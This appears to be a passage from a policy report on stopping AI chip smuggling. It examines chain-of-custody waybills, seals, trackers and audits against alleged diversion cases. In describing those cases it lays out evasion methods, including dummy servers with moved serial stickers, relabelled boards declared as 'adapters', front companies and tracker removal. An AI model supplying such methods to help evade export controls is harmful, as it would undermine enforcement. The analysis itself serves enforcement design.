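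A signature proves who wrote an entry and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the crate holds what the entry lists. A factory employee who packs 60 servers and signs for 64 creates a valid entry. The signature also identifies the writer only if nobody else can use the key. If six warehouse workers share one login, BIS can identify the company but not the person. The date can be wrong too, unless the system adds its own time stamp when it receives the entry.

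### Seals, handovers and customs stamps

After packing, the factory would put numbered, tamper-evident seals on each crate and add the seal numbers and photographs of the seals to the waybill. An intact seal with the right number is good evidence that nobody has opened the crate since it was sealed, but it doesn't show what the factory packed. A seal on the truck can't replace the seals on the crates, because someone might have sealed the truck with crates already missing.

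Thieves can also replace seals, as the drug gangs in Harithas's examples do. The CSIS report cites a claim that traffickers can open a shipping container and remove 100 kilograms of cocaine in as little as three minutes. A badly placed counterfeit seal can reveal the swap, so carriers should compare each seal with the factory's photograph as well as read its number.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that hardware used to verify AI agreements should make tampering evident, since making it impossible is too high a standard. The same applies to crates. A thief with a crowbar can open any crate, but the next person to handle it should be able to see that it was opened.

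At each handover, the two companies would scan every crate, check the seals, and sign the same entry recording the number, place and condition of the crates. Their interests usually conflict, which helps keep the entry accurate. The company handing over the cargo wants proof of every crate it delivered, while the company receiving it doesn't want to answer for crates it never got. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Haydn Belfield proposes holding the latest recorded holder responsible for a diverted chip, which would give a trucking company a strong reason to make its drivers count the crates. But if employees of both companies are involved in a theft, they can agree on a false number.

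The record also has to account for ordinary disruptions. If the airline sends 40 crates on one flight and 24 on the next, the software should create two linked waybills and check that their crate counts add up to 64. If a customs officer opens a crate, the waybill should show the old seal number, the new one and the reason the crate was opened.

A customs stamp may mean that an officer read the papers, X-rayed a crate, or opened it and compared the serial numbers. These checks provide very different levels of evidence, so the officer's entry should state which one took place. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) describes servers declared as electric components to avoid detection before reexport to another Asian country. An officer who checked only the declaration would have stamped a false description.

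The data centre would count the crates and check the seals on arrival. It would read the serial numbers and run the attestation check when it switched on the servers, which can be weeks later if the building isn't ready. Because the delivery signature proves only that the recipient accepted the listed crates, the waybill should record delivery and installation separately.

### Finding the missing servers

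Suppose the four crates disappear from a cargo warehouse at Kuala Lumpur airport. The table shows the records that the shipment would produce.

| Day | Event | Servers or crates recorded | What the record proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Factory packs and seals the crates | 64 | The builder vouched for the list of serial numbers |
| 0 | Forwarder collects them | 64 | The forwarder accepted responsibility for 64 crates |
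| 1 | Taiwanese customs clears the export | 64 | An officer approved the papers |
| 2 | Airline accepts the cargo | 64 | The airline accepted responsibility for 64 crates |
| 3 | Malaysian airport warehouse takes over | 64 | The warehouse accepted responsibility for 64 crates |
| 4 | Malaysian customs clears the import | 64 | An officer approved the papers |
| 5 | Trucking company collects the cargo | 60 | Both companies agree that 60 crates left the warehouse |
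| 6 | Data centre confirms delivery | 60 | The recipient accepted 60 crates |
| 20 | Data centre switches on the servers | 60 | 480 particular chips answered |

The loss first appears in the trucking company's scan on day 5, and the four unscanned crate numbers identify the 32 missing chips. The warehouse had signed for 64 crates on day 3, so investigators would start with its staff and security cameras. But they should also consider the airline, because the crates might already have been missing if a warehouse clerk signed for the whole consignment without counting. The record establishes who is accountable for the servers, but that party may not have taken them.

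If the driver also signed for 64 without counting, the data centre would discover the loss on day 6. If thieves put dummy servers in the crates and fitted convincing seals, every count would be 64, and nobody would notice the theft until the data centre tried to switch the servers on. If the data centre itself had arranged the diversion, it could sign for all 64 crates and the delivery record would look complete.

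### How soon BIS would know

Read literally, Harithas's monthly discrepancy report, which has a threshold of two to four weeks, might not cover the example, because the consignment did arrive, though four servers short. The reporting duty should apply to each server. He also doesn't specify whether the two to four weeks run from the sale, the departure or the expected delivery.

BIS would hear after 14 days at the earliest, if the threshold was two weeks and expired on the day a report was due. The longest delay would be 59 days, if the threshold was four weeks and expired just after the carrier had sent a report, since the next report could be up to 31 days away. On average, the wait for the next report would be about 15 days, so BIS would typically hear 29 to 43 days after the clock started. Any time the carrier was allowed for preparing the report would add to these delays.

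If the clock starts when the servers leave Taiwan, BIS would learn of the shortfall between day 14 and day 59, although the trucking company knew on day 5. If the company had to report a shortfall within 24 hours, BIS would know by day 6, which is 8 to 53 days sooner.

That difference matters because a cargo plane can fly from Kuala Lumpur to Hong Kong in about four hours, so two weeks gives thieves ample time to get four crates out of Malaysia. After a report on day 6, customs officers might still find the crates at a port, and investigators could ask for the warehouse's video before someone erased it. A report on day 59 would mainly help BIS notice companies that keep losing cargo, which is closer to Harithas's aim of using the reports to guide spot checks on sellers.

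However, faster reporting could produce many more false alarms. Suppose carriers handle 10,000 consignments a month, and BIS receives reports of 100 that are merely late and two that were stolen. Only about 2 percent of the reports would concern a theft. A 24-hour deadline for late deliveries would lower that share, since far more cargo is a day late than a month late. If 10 percent of consignments missed that deadline, BIS would have to look for the two thefts among about 1,000 reports, a serious burden for an agency with few staff.

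The solution is to treat late cargo and missing cargo differently. If someone counts 60 crates where there should be 64, the carrier should tell BIS within 24 hours. If a typhoon delays the whole consignment in Taipei, the company holding it could scan the crates again and enter a new delivery date. The company would have to notify BIS only if it couldn't show within, say, three days that it still had the crates. If companies could account for 95 of the 100 late consignments, BIS would receive five false alarms along with the two reports of theft.

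The system should also send the alert automatically when an expected scan is missing. Under Harithas's plan the carrier writes the report, so a dishonest employee could leave out a stolen shipment. The seller and the consignee should get the same alert. An honest buyer who paid for 64 servers and received 60 will complain anyway, probably well before the next monthly report.

### Physical trackers

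A tracking device can show where a crate goes without anyone scanning it. US authorities have secretly put such devices in some shipments of AI servers, according to the Reuters story *Uncle Sam is Watching* (Maritime Professional, August 2025). People in the server trade told Reuters that the trackers were usually in the packaging. Two of them described a 2024 shipment of Dell servers with large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers.

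The authorities placed trackers only in selected shipments under investigation, to detect diversion and build cases against smugglers. BIS is typically involved, and the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations may take part. Agents sometimes need only administrative approval, but a judge's warrant makes it easier to use the location data as evidence in a criminal case. Agents may ask for the company's consent or install a tracker without telling the company.

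Trackers were used in shipments long before AI chips. In 1985 the US Customs Service intercepted a crate from Hughes Aircraft at a Houston airport and put a tracker in it. Fortune (2025) notes that their use in chip shipments is relatively new, and Reuters couldn't establish how common it is. Dell said it wasn't aware of a government initiative to put trackers in its shipments, and NVIDIA told Tom's Hardware that it doesn't install secret trackers in its products.

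Smugglers responded by searching for the devices. Two resellers in China told Reuters that they regularly inspected diverted servers for trackers, and another person had seen pictures and videos of resellers removing them. In a US criminal case from August 2025, an alleged conspirator told one of the defendants to check servers containing H200s for a tracker, adding "you must look for it carefully". These searches take time, but a smuggler who finds a tracker learns that someone is investigating.

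A tracker reports only its own location, so if thieves leave it in a Malaysian warehouse, it will keep reporting that location while the servers travel to China. Its battery can also run out, and metal can block its signal. A custody record doesn't need a battery or a signal, but it depends on people to enter the truth. Because the two methods fail in different ways, each is a useful check on the other. For example, if the data centre has signed for 64 crates but a tracker from one of them is moving towards Hong Kong, somebody should investigate.

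According to Tom's Hardware, putting several trackers in every server would be prohibitively expensive. Tracking a sample of crates could still help. Suppose the shipper puts trackers in 8 of the 64 crates and thieves take four at random. The chance that at least one stolen crate has a tracker is about 42 percent. With 16 trackers, it rises to 69 percent. The custody record would show that all four crates were missing, but finding out where they went would require a tracker.

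Neither inventory management tools nor satellite-based tracking is secure enough to prove where chips are after delivery. The CSET location study that Tavenner discusses judged methods on whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and found that these two fell short on security. Proving location after delivery is harder than tracking cargo in transit because the company that holds the chips may be the one hiding them.

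Carriers could declare ordinary trackers on the waybill, but BIS should keep covert trackers out of the custody system, because otherwise a bribed clerk could look up which crates to avoid.

### Who may see the data

A rival could use the custody record to learn how many servers a cloud company was buying and when they would arrive, and a thief could use it to learn which truck to rob. Each party should therefore see only the parts of the record it needs.

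| Party | Access |
|---|---|
| Airline or trucking company | Crate and seal numbers, weights, and collection and delivery points for its own leg |
| Server builder | Handovers and changes of classification for the servers it built |
| Customs officer | Goods, value, parties and permits for cargo entering or leaving the country |
| Consignee | Contents and progress of its own shipments |
| BIS | Alerts and licence details, with the full record on request |

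The trucking company in the example doesn't need to know the price of the servers or the chips' serial numbers. But the builder needs to see the classification so that it can notice if someone at the forwarder has changed it. The system should also log every search so that BIS can find out who looked up a shipment before it disappeared.

It is less clear where the full record should be kept. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a central registry of chips' serial numbers, owners, locations and declared uses. Investigators could search it quickly, but so could a foreign intelligence service that broke into it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which defends the Chip Security Act, instead describes an arrangement in which companies would hold the location data themselves and pass on only credible evidence of a problem. That would expose less information, but each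 company would have to decide whether evidence that might embarrass it was credible.

As a compromise, builders and carriers could keep the full entries and send BIS only the hashes, crate counts and deadlines. BIS could then detect a missing scan without knowing the price or the serial numbers. If BIS later demanded the full record, it could recalculate the hashes to check that the company hadn't changed anything.

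If the system hashed each serial number separately, someone could recover the original numbers by trying every combination. The serial numbers in NVIDIA's guide have 13 digits, which allows 10 trillion combinations, and a computer that tried 10 billion a second could work through them all in about 17 minutes. Adding a long random number to each serial number before hashing would prevent this, as long as the company kept the random number secret.

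Someone also has to check the records against the actual servers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* warns that a custody system without routine verification could become symbolic. Belfield thinks random audits would probably be enough, since anyone training a frontier AI model needs so many chips that an auditor needn't check all of them. IAPS suggests BIS could accredit independent auditors, though no such accreditation exists yet. The auditors could examine confidential records and report only the problems they found. BIS should choose which shipments they examine, because a company would be tempted to offer its best ones.

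Foreign buyers may still object to giving the US government detailed records of what is in their data centres. Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA in July 2025 over concerns that its chips might contain backdoors, which the company denied. A custody record is easier to defend against that concern because it adds nothing to the chip and gives nobody control over it. But a Malaysian cloud company might reasonably fear that American officials would share its purchasing plans with an American competitor. The regulation that creates the waybill should therefore restrict use of the data to export enforcement, state which other agencies and governments may receive it, and set penalties for leaks.

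## What known smuggling cases show about the scheme

In the hypothetical shipment from Taiwan, thieves took four crates from an honest buyer, and the custody record quickly showed where they went missing. None of the main known smuggling cases clearly fits that pattern. Prosecutors say the buyer was part of the scheme in most of them. The buyer received the servers it had ordered, so a certified carrier would have had nothing to report. The servers went to China later in a separate shipment.

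The scheme would have worked better against a few shipments, including one that a single courier took from North Carolina to Hong Kong. Only some of the defendants have pleaded guilty, so the accounts of what the others did are allegations that a court may reject.

### Supermicro and the dummy servers

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people in the largest case so far: Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Supermicro; Steven Chang, general manager of its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. Supermicro is not a defendant and says the three deceived it.

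According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang had a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, order servers and pose as the end user. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan, and then delivered them to Company-1 in another country. Company-1 had a shipping and logistics company repack them in unmarked boxes before they went to China.

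Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, some of which may not have been diverted. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. That would be roughly 1,800 servers in three weeks if each cost about $280,000, the price implied by an order in a later Californian case, or fewer if these models cost more.

A certified carrier would have delivered the servers to Company-1 on time, and every company along the way could honestly have signed for them. The chain of custody broke only when Company-1 had the servers repacked. If BIS had also required certified carriers for later moves, Company-1 could have ignored the rule, because a digital record includes only the moves that someone enters. Company-1 would still have needed a logistics company willing to handle hundreds of crates outside the system, which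 might have slowed it down.

Supermicro's compliance team became suspicious and, as Company-1's purchases grew, put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data centre space for all the servers it was buying.

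In August 2025 the compliance team counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors say the inspectors saw non-working replicas that the defendants had put in place after the real servers left for China.

The Commerce Department planned its own inspection that December. On December 18, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto dummy servers and their boxes. Sun then allegedly answered questions while pretending to be an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

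An inspector who compared those stickers with a custody record might have found a match. But turning on a few servers would have exposed the replicas, because a replica can't answer an attestation request. The most useful part of the record for this inspection would have been the factory's electronic list of chips, since the signatures collected along the route were probably genuine.

The waybill could also have raised suspicion by recording installation separately from delivery, since it would have shown thousands of Company-1's servers marked as delivered but never switched on. Company-1 could have blamed construction delays and produced the false leases as evidence, but BIS would have had a reason to visit months earlier.

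The case also shows a weakness in letting the server builder write the first entry on the waybill. This arrangement protects against a dishonest forwarder, but here prosecutors accuse a board member and a general manager at the builder itself. Alerts about missing scans or installations should therefore go directly to BIS as well as to the builder, where a senior employee could suppress them.

Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). EconoTimes dates his plea agreement to November 12. The agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask, and a judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains at large.

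### Megaspeed's alleged role

On December 8, 2026, prosecutors announced a superseding indictment, which replaces or adds to an earlier one (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). The new indictment connects the Supermicro allegations to Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that rented NVIDIA chips to Chinese customers.

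The new defendant is Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company who works with Megaspeed, according to CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026). His company makes components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to Viviani's *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case* (2026). Prosecutors allege that he was working on Megaspeed's behalf (Associated Press, *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China*, 2026). All three defendants are technology executives (Oreskovic, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*, 2026), so Megaspeed itself is not one of them.

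Megaspeed is an important test of the scheme because of its size. C4ADS cites press reports that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of NVIDIA hardware between 2022 and 2025, more than any other company in Southeast Asia. C4ADS also found that Megaspeed's ownership is complicated and that its owners may have ties to China. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

Epoch AI treated Supermicro and Megaspeed as separate cases, and together they made up most of its total for known smuggling. If the link between the cases means that some of the servers are the same, Epoch AI counted those servers twice.

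Certified transport would probably have done little to stop a company like Megaspeed from diverting chips. Megaspeed had a real business and a plausible reason to order large numbers of servers, so the deliveries would have looked normal. Any diversion would most likely have happened after Megaspeed or a partner had signed for the servers.

### Operation Gatekeeper

In a smaller case, which investigators called Operation Gatekeeper, smugglers changed their methods when one route failed. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. The Wire China, which reconstructed the scheme from court papers, puts the number of chips at around 7,000.

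Hsu first paid Lenovo $10.8 million for 60 baseboards, circuit boards that each hold up to eight chips. He told Lenovo that the end user was in the United States, but the real buyer was in Shenzhen. In November 2024 an international logistics company collected the boards from Lenovo's North Carolina distribution centre and took them to New York, then flew them to Singapore and on to Hong Kong. Hsu's papers described them as "Computer Servers", according to Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*.

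Certified transport would have had its best chance of detecting diversion with this shipment. If Lenovo had listed the product and its American end user on a waybill, the courier would have seen that the destination didn't match when someone booked the flight to Singapore. The onward flight to Hong Kong should have set off another alert.

But that would work only if the record began with the domestic delivery. Lenovo described the transaction as a standard American sale, and Hsu never obtained an export licence, so licence conditions, the easiest way to start the scheme, would not have applied. Even with a waybill for the domestic journey, Hsu could have accepted the boards at an American address and booked a new shipment under a false description.

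In a second, much larger order, Hsu agreed to buy 300 baseboards holding 2,400 chips for $55.6 million, this time claiming that the end user was an AI company in Thailand. The actual buyer was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company. In February 2025, BIS agents intercepted the first 32 boards in Atlanta without help from certified carriers.

The Wire China found evidence that Fortune Global was controlled by Shengda, a Shenzhen company that offers logistics for data centres and advertises branches in ten countries. Shengda claims to be a certified NVIDIA partner but isn't on NVIDIA's list. A company like this might apply to become a certified carrier, and could look well qualified unless BIS checked whether it was also buying chips.

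After the Atlanta seizure, the smugglers used warehouses around New York. Fanyue Gong, who ran an IT business there, allegedly directed workers through a group chat to cover NVIDIA's labels with ones for an invented brand, SANDKYAN. The smugglers then declared the boards as "adapters" and sent them to Canada, probably on their way to China. Investigators identified five shipments to the warehouses, and some of the chips came from a supplier in Massachusetts rather than from Hsu.

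In this case, the chain of custody broke in the warehouse. A carrier could have delivered Lenovo's boards there with every seal intact, and the next carrier would still have received boxes with a different brand, a harmless description and no waybill. Its staff would have had to open a box and recognise the contents to discover the problem. A rule requiring certified carriers for controlled chips does little when a carrier doesn't know it has them.

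In May 2025, BIS received a tip about pallets of NVIDIA chips in a New Jersey warehouse, sent an undercover agent and quietly removed the chips. The smugglers thought thieves had taken them, and someone affiliated with Fortune Global offered the agent $1 million for their return. The smugglers sent a team to inspect the boards, paid the ransom and arrived with three large trucks. Agents then detained the goods. A consignee with illegal cargo has good reason not to report a loss, so BIS can't rely on buyers to report losses that a carrier doesn't.

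Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. Prosecutors also charged Gong and Benlin Yuan, who both pleaded not guilty. Yuan heads an IT company in Virginia and allegedly recruited people to inspect the chips for Fortune Global.

### Front companies in Florida and California

Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, never took part in a property deal despite its name. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens And Chinese Nationals Arrested For Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes how its owners, Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li, allegedly used it to buy NVIDIA chips and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The group exported 400 A100s in two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, which involved ten supercomputers containing H100s and 50 separate H200s. Prosecutors say the group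 received more than $3.89 million from China.

Brian Raymond, who allegedly took part in the conspiracy, supplied the hardware. His Alabama company, Bitworks, had acquired it legally, according to Tom's Hardware's *Four Americans charged with smuggling Nvidia GPUs and HPE supercomputers to China*. Ho allegedly provided or arranged false contracts and export declarations, while Li organised the routes.

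A forwarder trained on Harithas's steel mill example might have asked why an estate agency was exporting AI chips. But the owners could have avoided that question by giving the company a less suspicious name.

Prosecutors charged Ho, Li, Raymond and a fourth person, Jing Chen, in November 2025. Axelbank (2026) reported in *Man pleads guilty in $4 million Tampa scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips* that a Tampa man who had used a fake real estate office had pleaded guilty. These details match the Janford case.

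The Californian case is much larger. On October 1, 2026, agents arrested Greg Lui, whose company, EarthMade Computer, sold technology near Los Angeles. The U.S. Department of Justice announced a three-count indictment in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) over servers allegedly sold to China through third countries with false paperwork. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that the alleged scheme ran from 2023 to 2024 and used Malaysia and Singapore. One order was for 27 servers at about $7.6 million. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) traces the servers from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur and then to China.

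A custody record would probably have shown normal arrivals in Malaysia or Singapore. EconoTimes reports that in one Los Angeles case, the papers looked valid when the goods left because exports to those countries did not then require a licence. They now do under the November 2026 rule, so BIS could examine the buyer before the servers shipped.

The payments were more suspicious than the route, because shipping companies normally charge to move servers and don't pay for them. Kovar reports that two shipping companies based in Malaysia allegedly paid EarthMade over $176 million in the first ten months of 2024. These payments and Fortune Global's role in Operation Gatekeeper are a strong argument for making certified carriers prove that they have no stake in the cargo. A carrier that is secretly the buyer, or pays on the buyer's behalf, has a strong incentive to confirm a false delivery.

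### The Taiwanese indictment

On August 24, 2026, prosecutors in the Taiwanese port city of Keelung charged nine people over 130 servers containing B300s, a recent NVIDIA chip. They allege that 74 of the servers entered China.

The EconoTimes report on the indictment gives neither a value nor a route, so it is unclear where the chain of custody broke. If someone removed 74 servers before the rest reached the consignee, a record of individual servers would have exposed the shortfall. That record would not have helped if the consignee received all 130 and sent 74 on later. The case is a good reason to make carriers account for every server, since a report that the shipment arrived could be true either way.

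### A scheme that sellers stopped

Matthew Kelly, Stanley Yi Zheng and Tommy Shad English allegedly planned to buy servers for Chinese customers while naming false end users in Thailand. Gerut (2026) reports in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* that English ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, of which 600 contained chips that needed a licence for China. The order failed because of one company's compliance controls. The group then tried to order another 500 servers, which also failed. In March 2026, Zheng was arrested and the other two surrendered.

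Certified transport would have been irrelevant because nothing shipped. The order was worth about as much as all the hardware in Operation Gatekeeper, and a seller's checks stopped it at little cost. Such checks don't always work, as when Hsu successfully lied to Lenovo's compliance team.

### How the scheme would have done

The table shows how the scheme would apply to each case if the waybill listed every server and missing servers were reported promptly. Unless stated otherwise, it is based on no certified transport after the first delivery.

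| Case | Kind of diversion | Would certified carriers and a custody record have stopped or exposed it? | What else was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | Alleged false end user, then onward shipment | Probably not, because Company-1 received the servers | Independent inspectors who could switch servers on |
| Megaspeed | Alleged onward shipment | Probably not, though serial numbers would have made audits easier | Checks on ownership and repeated audits |
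| Gatekeeper, first shipment | False end user | Probably, if the record had covered the journey from Lenovo | Better checks on Hsu and his company |
| Gatekeeper, relabelled boards | Onward shipment from American warehouses | Probably not, because the next carrier saw false labels | A tip and undercover work |
| Janford Realtor | Front company and an allegedly complicit seller | Possibly, if a forwarder had questioned the buyer | Checks on the buyer and inspections before export |
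| California | Alleged false end users, then onward shipment | Perhaps exposed, if carriers had to disclose payments | Licences for the first destination and checks on payments |
| Taiwan | Unclear | Only if the servers disappeared before delivery | Depends on where they left the declared route |
| Thai orders | Alleged false end user | No, because nothing shipped | The seller's checks, which worked |

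The chain-of-custody record would probably have stopped only one shipment, worth $10.8 million. In several other cases, it might have given investigators a lead. The scheme would be more likely to catch careless smugglers if BIS extended it to later moves of the chips, but smugglers who relabelled chips or moved them undeclared could still avoid it.

The results look worse when weighted by value. Dennis adds up the alleged amounts in the Supermicro, Californian, Gatekeeper and Janford cases and gets about $974 million, though the total mixes the value of servers with payments received. Just over half of that is the $510 million that prosecutors say Company-1 diverted in a few weeks in the Supermicro case, one of the clearest examples of genuine deliveries to a colluding buyer. If all $2.5 billion of Company-1's purchases went to China, the case's share would rise to about 84 percent.

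### Tang's argument about Megaspeed

Christopher Tang of the UCLA Anderson School of Management is more optimistic about tracking. He claims in IndustryWeek's *Nvidia’s Reckoning Exposes the Blind Spots of Global Supply Chains* (2026) that better traceability, shared data and enforceable audits would have prevented the Megaspeed diversion entirely. The article was published on the day of the superseding indictment.

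Sellers seem to have known little about where their chips went. According to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026), NVIDIA attributed $23.7 billion of its fiscal 2025 revenue to customers billed in Singapore, but shipments to Singapore came to less than 2 percent. Records of where the servers went would have been much more useful than invoices. They would also have given auditors a list of the chips that Megaspeed should have had. NVIDIA at first couldn't find about 50,000 of those chips and later said it had identified nearly all of them, which suggests that a reliable list would at least have prevented a lot of confusion.

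Shared data might have helped even more. A seller sees its own orders, a customs service sees imports, and a data centre operator knows how much power its building can supply. Suppose a company had imported 5,000 servers but could run only 1,000. No single delivery would look wrong, but someone who saw both figures would ask where the other 4,000 were. This comparison could also have exposed Company-1's false leases, if investigators had obtained the capacity figures from the building's owner instead of from Company-1.

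Audits are the most important part of Tang's proposal, because they could reveal that chips had been moved after delivery. But an audit can fail, as in the Supermicro case, where prosecutors say the servers the compliance team counted were replicas. Tang's condition that audits be enforceable is therefore essential. Auditors would need the right to arrive without warning, choose which servers to test and refuse the buyer's help.

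Even good audits might come too late to prevent the first diversion. If smugglers can move $510 million of servers in a few weeks, quarterly inspections leave time for several such operations before anyone notices. Limiting the loss is a more realistic aim than preventing every diversion, and BIS could do so by withholding approval for a second batch until auditors had located the first.

Tang's claim is also too strong because prosecutors haven't proved that Megaspeed diverted anything, and it is hard to be sure a control would have stopped an alleged diversion when its mechanism is still in dispute. His package would probably have made a large diversion through Megaspeed riskier and easier to investigate. Most of that benefit would have come from the shared data and audits, which a scheme limited to certified carriers wouldn't provide.

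### Which of the eleven tactics appear

Two of the tactics in Harithas's CSIS report are the most common in the cases. Most of the cases involve front or shell companies. In the Supermicro, Gatekeeper, Janford and Californian cases, chips also passed through other countries on the way to China, a tactic he calls transshipment.

Two other methods that Harithas described appear in a different form. He expected smugglers to buy surplus stock from small resellers that were careless or ignorant of the rules, but prosecutors allege that Raymond knew what Janford was doing. The SANDKYAN boards resemble his example of chips hidden in other electronics, but the smugglers changed the labels and the declaration instead of hiding the boards inside something else.

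It is hard to tell whether small private couriers mattered, because prosecutors haven't named the logistics company that repacked Company-1's servers. In Operation Gatekeeper, however, an international company carried the first shipment. Using a large carrier, as Harithas prefers, would not have helped there unless the carrier had better information about the cargo.

The other six tactics don't appear in these cases: bribing customs officials, using human carriers, hiding chips in ordinary goods, taking them apart, adding them to someone else's container, and using submersibles. The cases include methods Harithas didn't list, such as recruiting insiders at the seller and showing inspectors dummy servers. His four stages end with transshipment, so they leave out the period after delivery, when some of the most elaborate deception allegedly took place.

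### Why the known cases may mislead

Prosecuted cases are a biased sample of smuggling because American prosecutors need evidence they can obtain and, preferably, defendants they can arrest. Most of their cases involve an American seller, a US resident or payments through American banks. A company in Singapore that bought Taiwanese servers and sent them to China might leave much less evidence that American prosecutors could obtain. Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that Operation Gatekeeper raised the question of how many similar schemes there were, since the scheme ran directly through the United States, where enforcement is more active.

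Small purchases are also easy to miss. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted NVIDIA chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Sellers had bundled the chips into much larger contracts. The purchase records show that chips arrived but not who smuggled them, and C4ADS thinks its findings almost certainly understate the real volume.

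*Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China* (Clough, 2026) reports a lesser-known prosecution, in which a Chinese national living in southern California pleaded guilty in January 2026 to a conspiracy involving AI chips worth tens of millions of dollars. David Rybicki, a lawyer who handles export control cases, told Gerut that most investigations take years, so today's charges mainly show the methods used from 2023 to 2025. Smugglers may already be adapting to the licences that Malaysia and Singapore have required since November 2026.

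The absence of bribery from the cases is weak evidence that bribery is rare. American prosecutors would have trouble discovering a payment to a customs officer in Southeast Asia, and the officer's own government might not publicise it. Prosecutors would also have trouble discovering chips hidden in other cargo, because successful smuggling leaves no seizure to investigate.

Honest buyers whose servers were stolen would complain to the seller, their insurer and probably the police. Some thefts might be recorded only as ordinary cargo crime, with nobody checking whether the servers reached China. But if theft supplied a large share of the hundreds of thousands of chips smuggled there, many buyers would have lost very expensive equipment, and at least a few would probably have said so publicly.

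## Checking that chips stay where they were delivered

A logistics provider's record ends when the data centre signs for the crates. In most of the known smuggling cases, the servers seem to have left for China after such a delivery. To detect this, BIS would have to keep checking on chips after they arrive. It could send inspectors, require owners to report resales, reward people who expose smuggling, or have the chips answer timed signals that show roughly where they are. The custody record would help with all of these, mostly because it contains the factory's list of serial numbers.

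### End-use checks and random sampling

In an end-use check, government inspectors confirm that exported goods are at the location and with the recipient listed in the export documents. BIS has few people to do this. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, the CNAS report behind the notification duty mentioned earlier, Grunewald and Fist (2025) counted six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia. Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments reportedly limit what BIS can investigate inside China. Inspectors are therefore unlikely to find a smuggled server once it reaches China, so they need to notice that it is missing from the country where it was delivered, such as Malaysia.

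An inspector doesn't have to test every server. Suppose the Malaysian data centre in the earlier example received all 64 servers and later sent about 10 percent of them, or six, to China. If the inspector picks *n* of the 64 at random, the chance of picking at least one missing server is

*P*(*n*) = 1 − *C*(58, *n*) / *C*(64, *n*),

where *C*(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*.

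| Servers checked | Chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 66% |
| 20 | 91% |
| 25 | 96% |

Inspectors need to check a much smaller share of the servers at larger sites. If a data centre had 6,400 servers and 10 percent were missing, a random check of 29 would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If 1 percent were missing, the inspector would have to check about 290 for the same odds. Sampling is therefore good at catching a company that diverts servers in bulk, but can easily miss one that diverts a few.

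The inspector has to draw the sample from the factory's list of serial numbers, because a sample picked from the racks can't reveal missing machines. The inspector should also check that the chosen servers switch on and pass attestation, since smugglers may have put out dummies, as prosecutors allege they did in the Supermicro case.

How soon a check finds missing chips depends on the inspection schedule. If inspectors come every January, a company that ships its servers away in February has most of a year before anyone looks. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice, as some nuclear inspections are, because otherwise a company can move incriminating items away before the auditors arrive. A company that has diverted chips usually needs time to bring replicas in instead, and surprise inspections give it less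 time to do so.

### Reports of resale and a registry of owners

Grunewald and Fist's notification duty, which covers resales as well as shipments, would require the Singaporean reseller in the earlier example to report selling its fifty servers to the cloud company in Malaysia. BIS could then compare the report with the waybill and ask about any serial numbers that didn't match.

Because the duty starts above 100 controlled items, BIS would have to define what counts as an item. Fifty servers are below the threshold if each server counts as one item, but above it if BIS counts the 400 chips inside. BIS would also need to add up a company's sales over time, or a smuggler could sell 100 chips every week without reporting anything.

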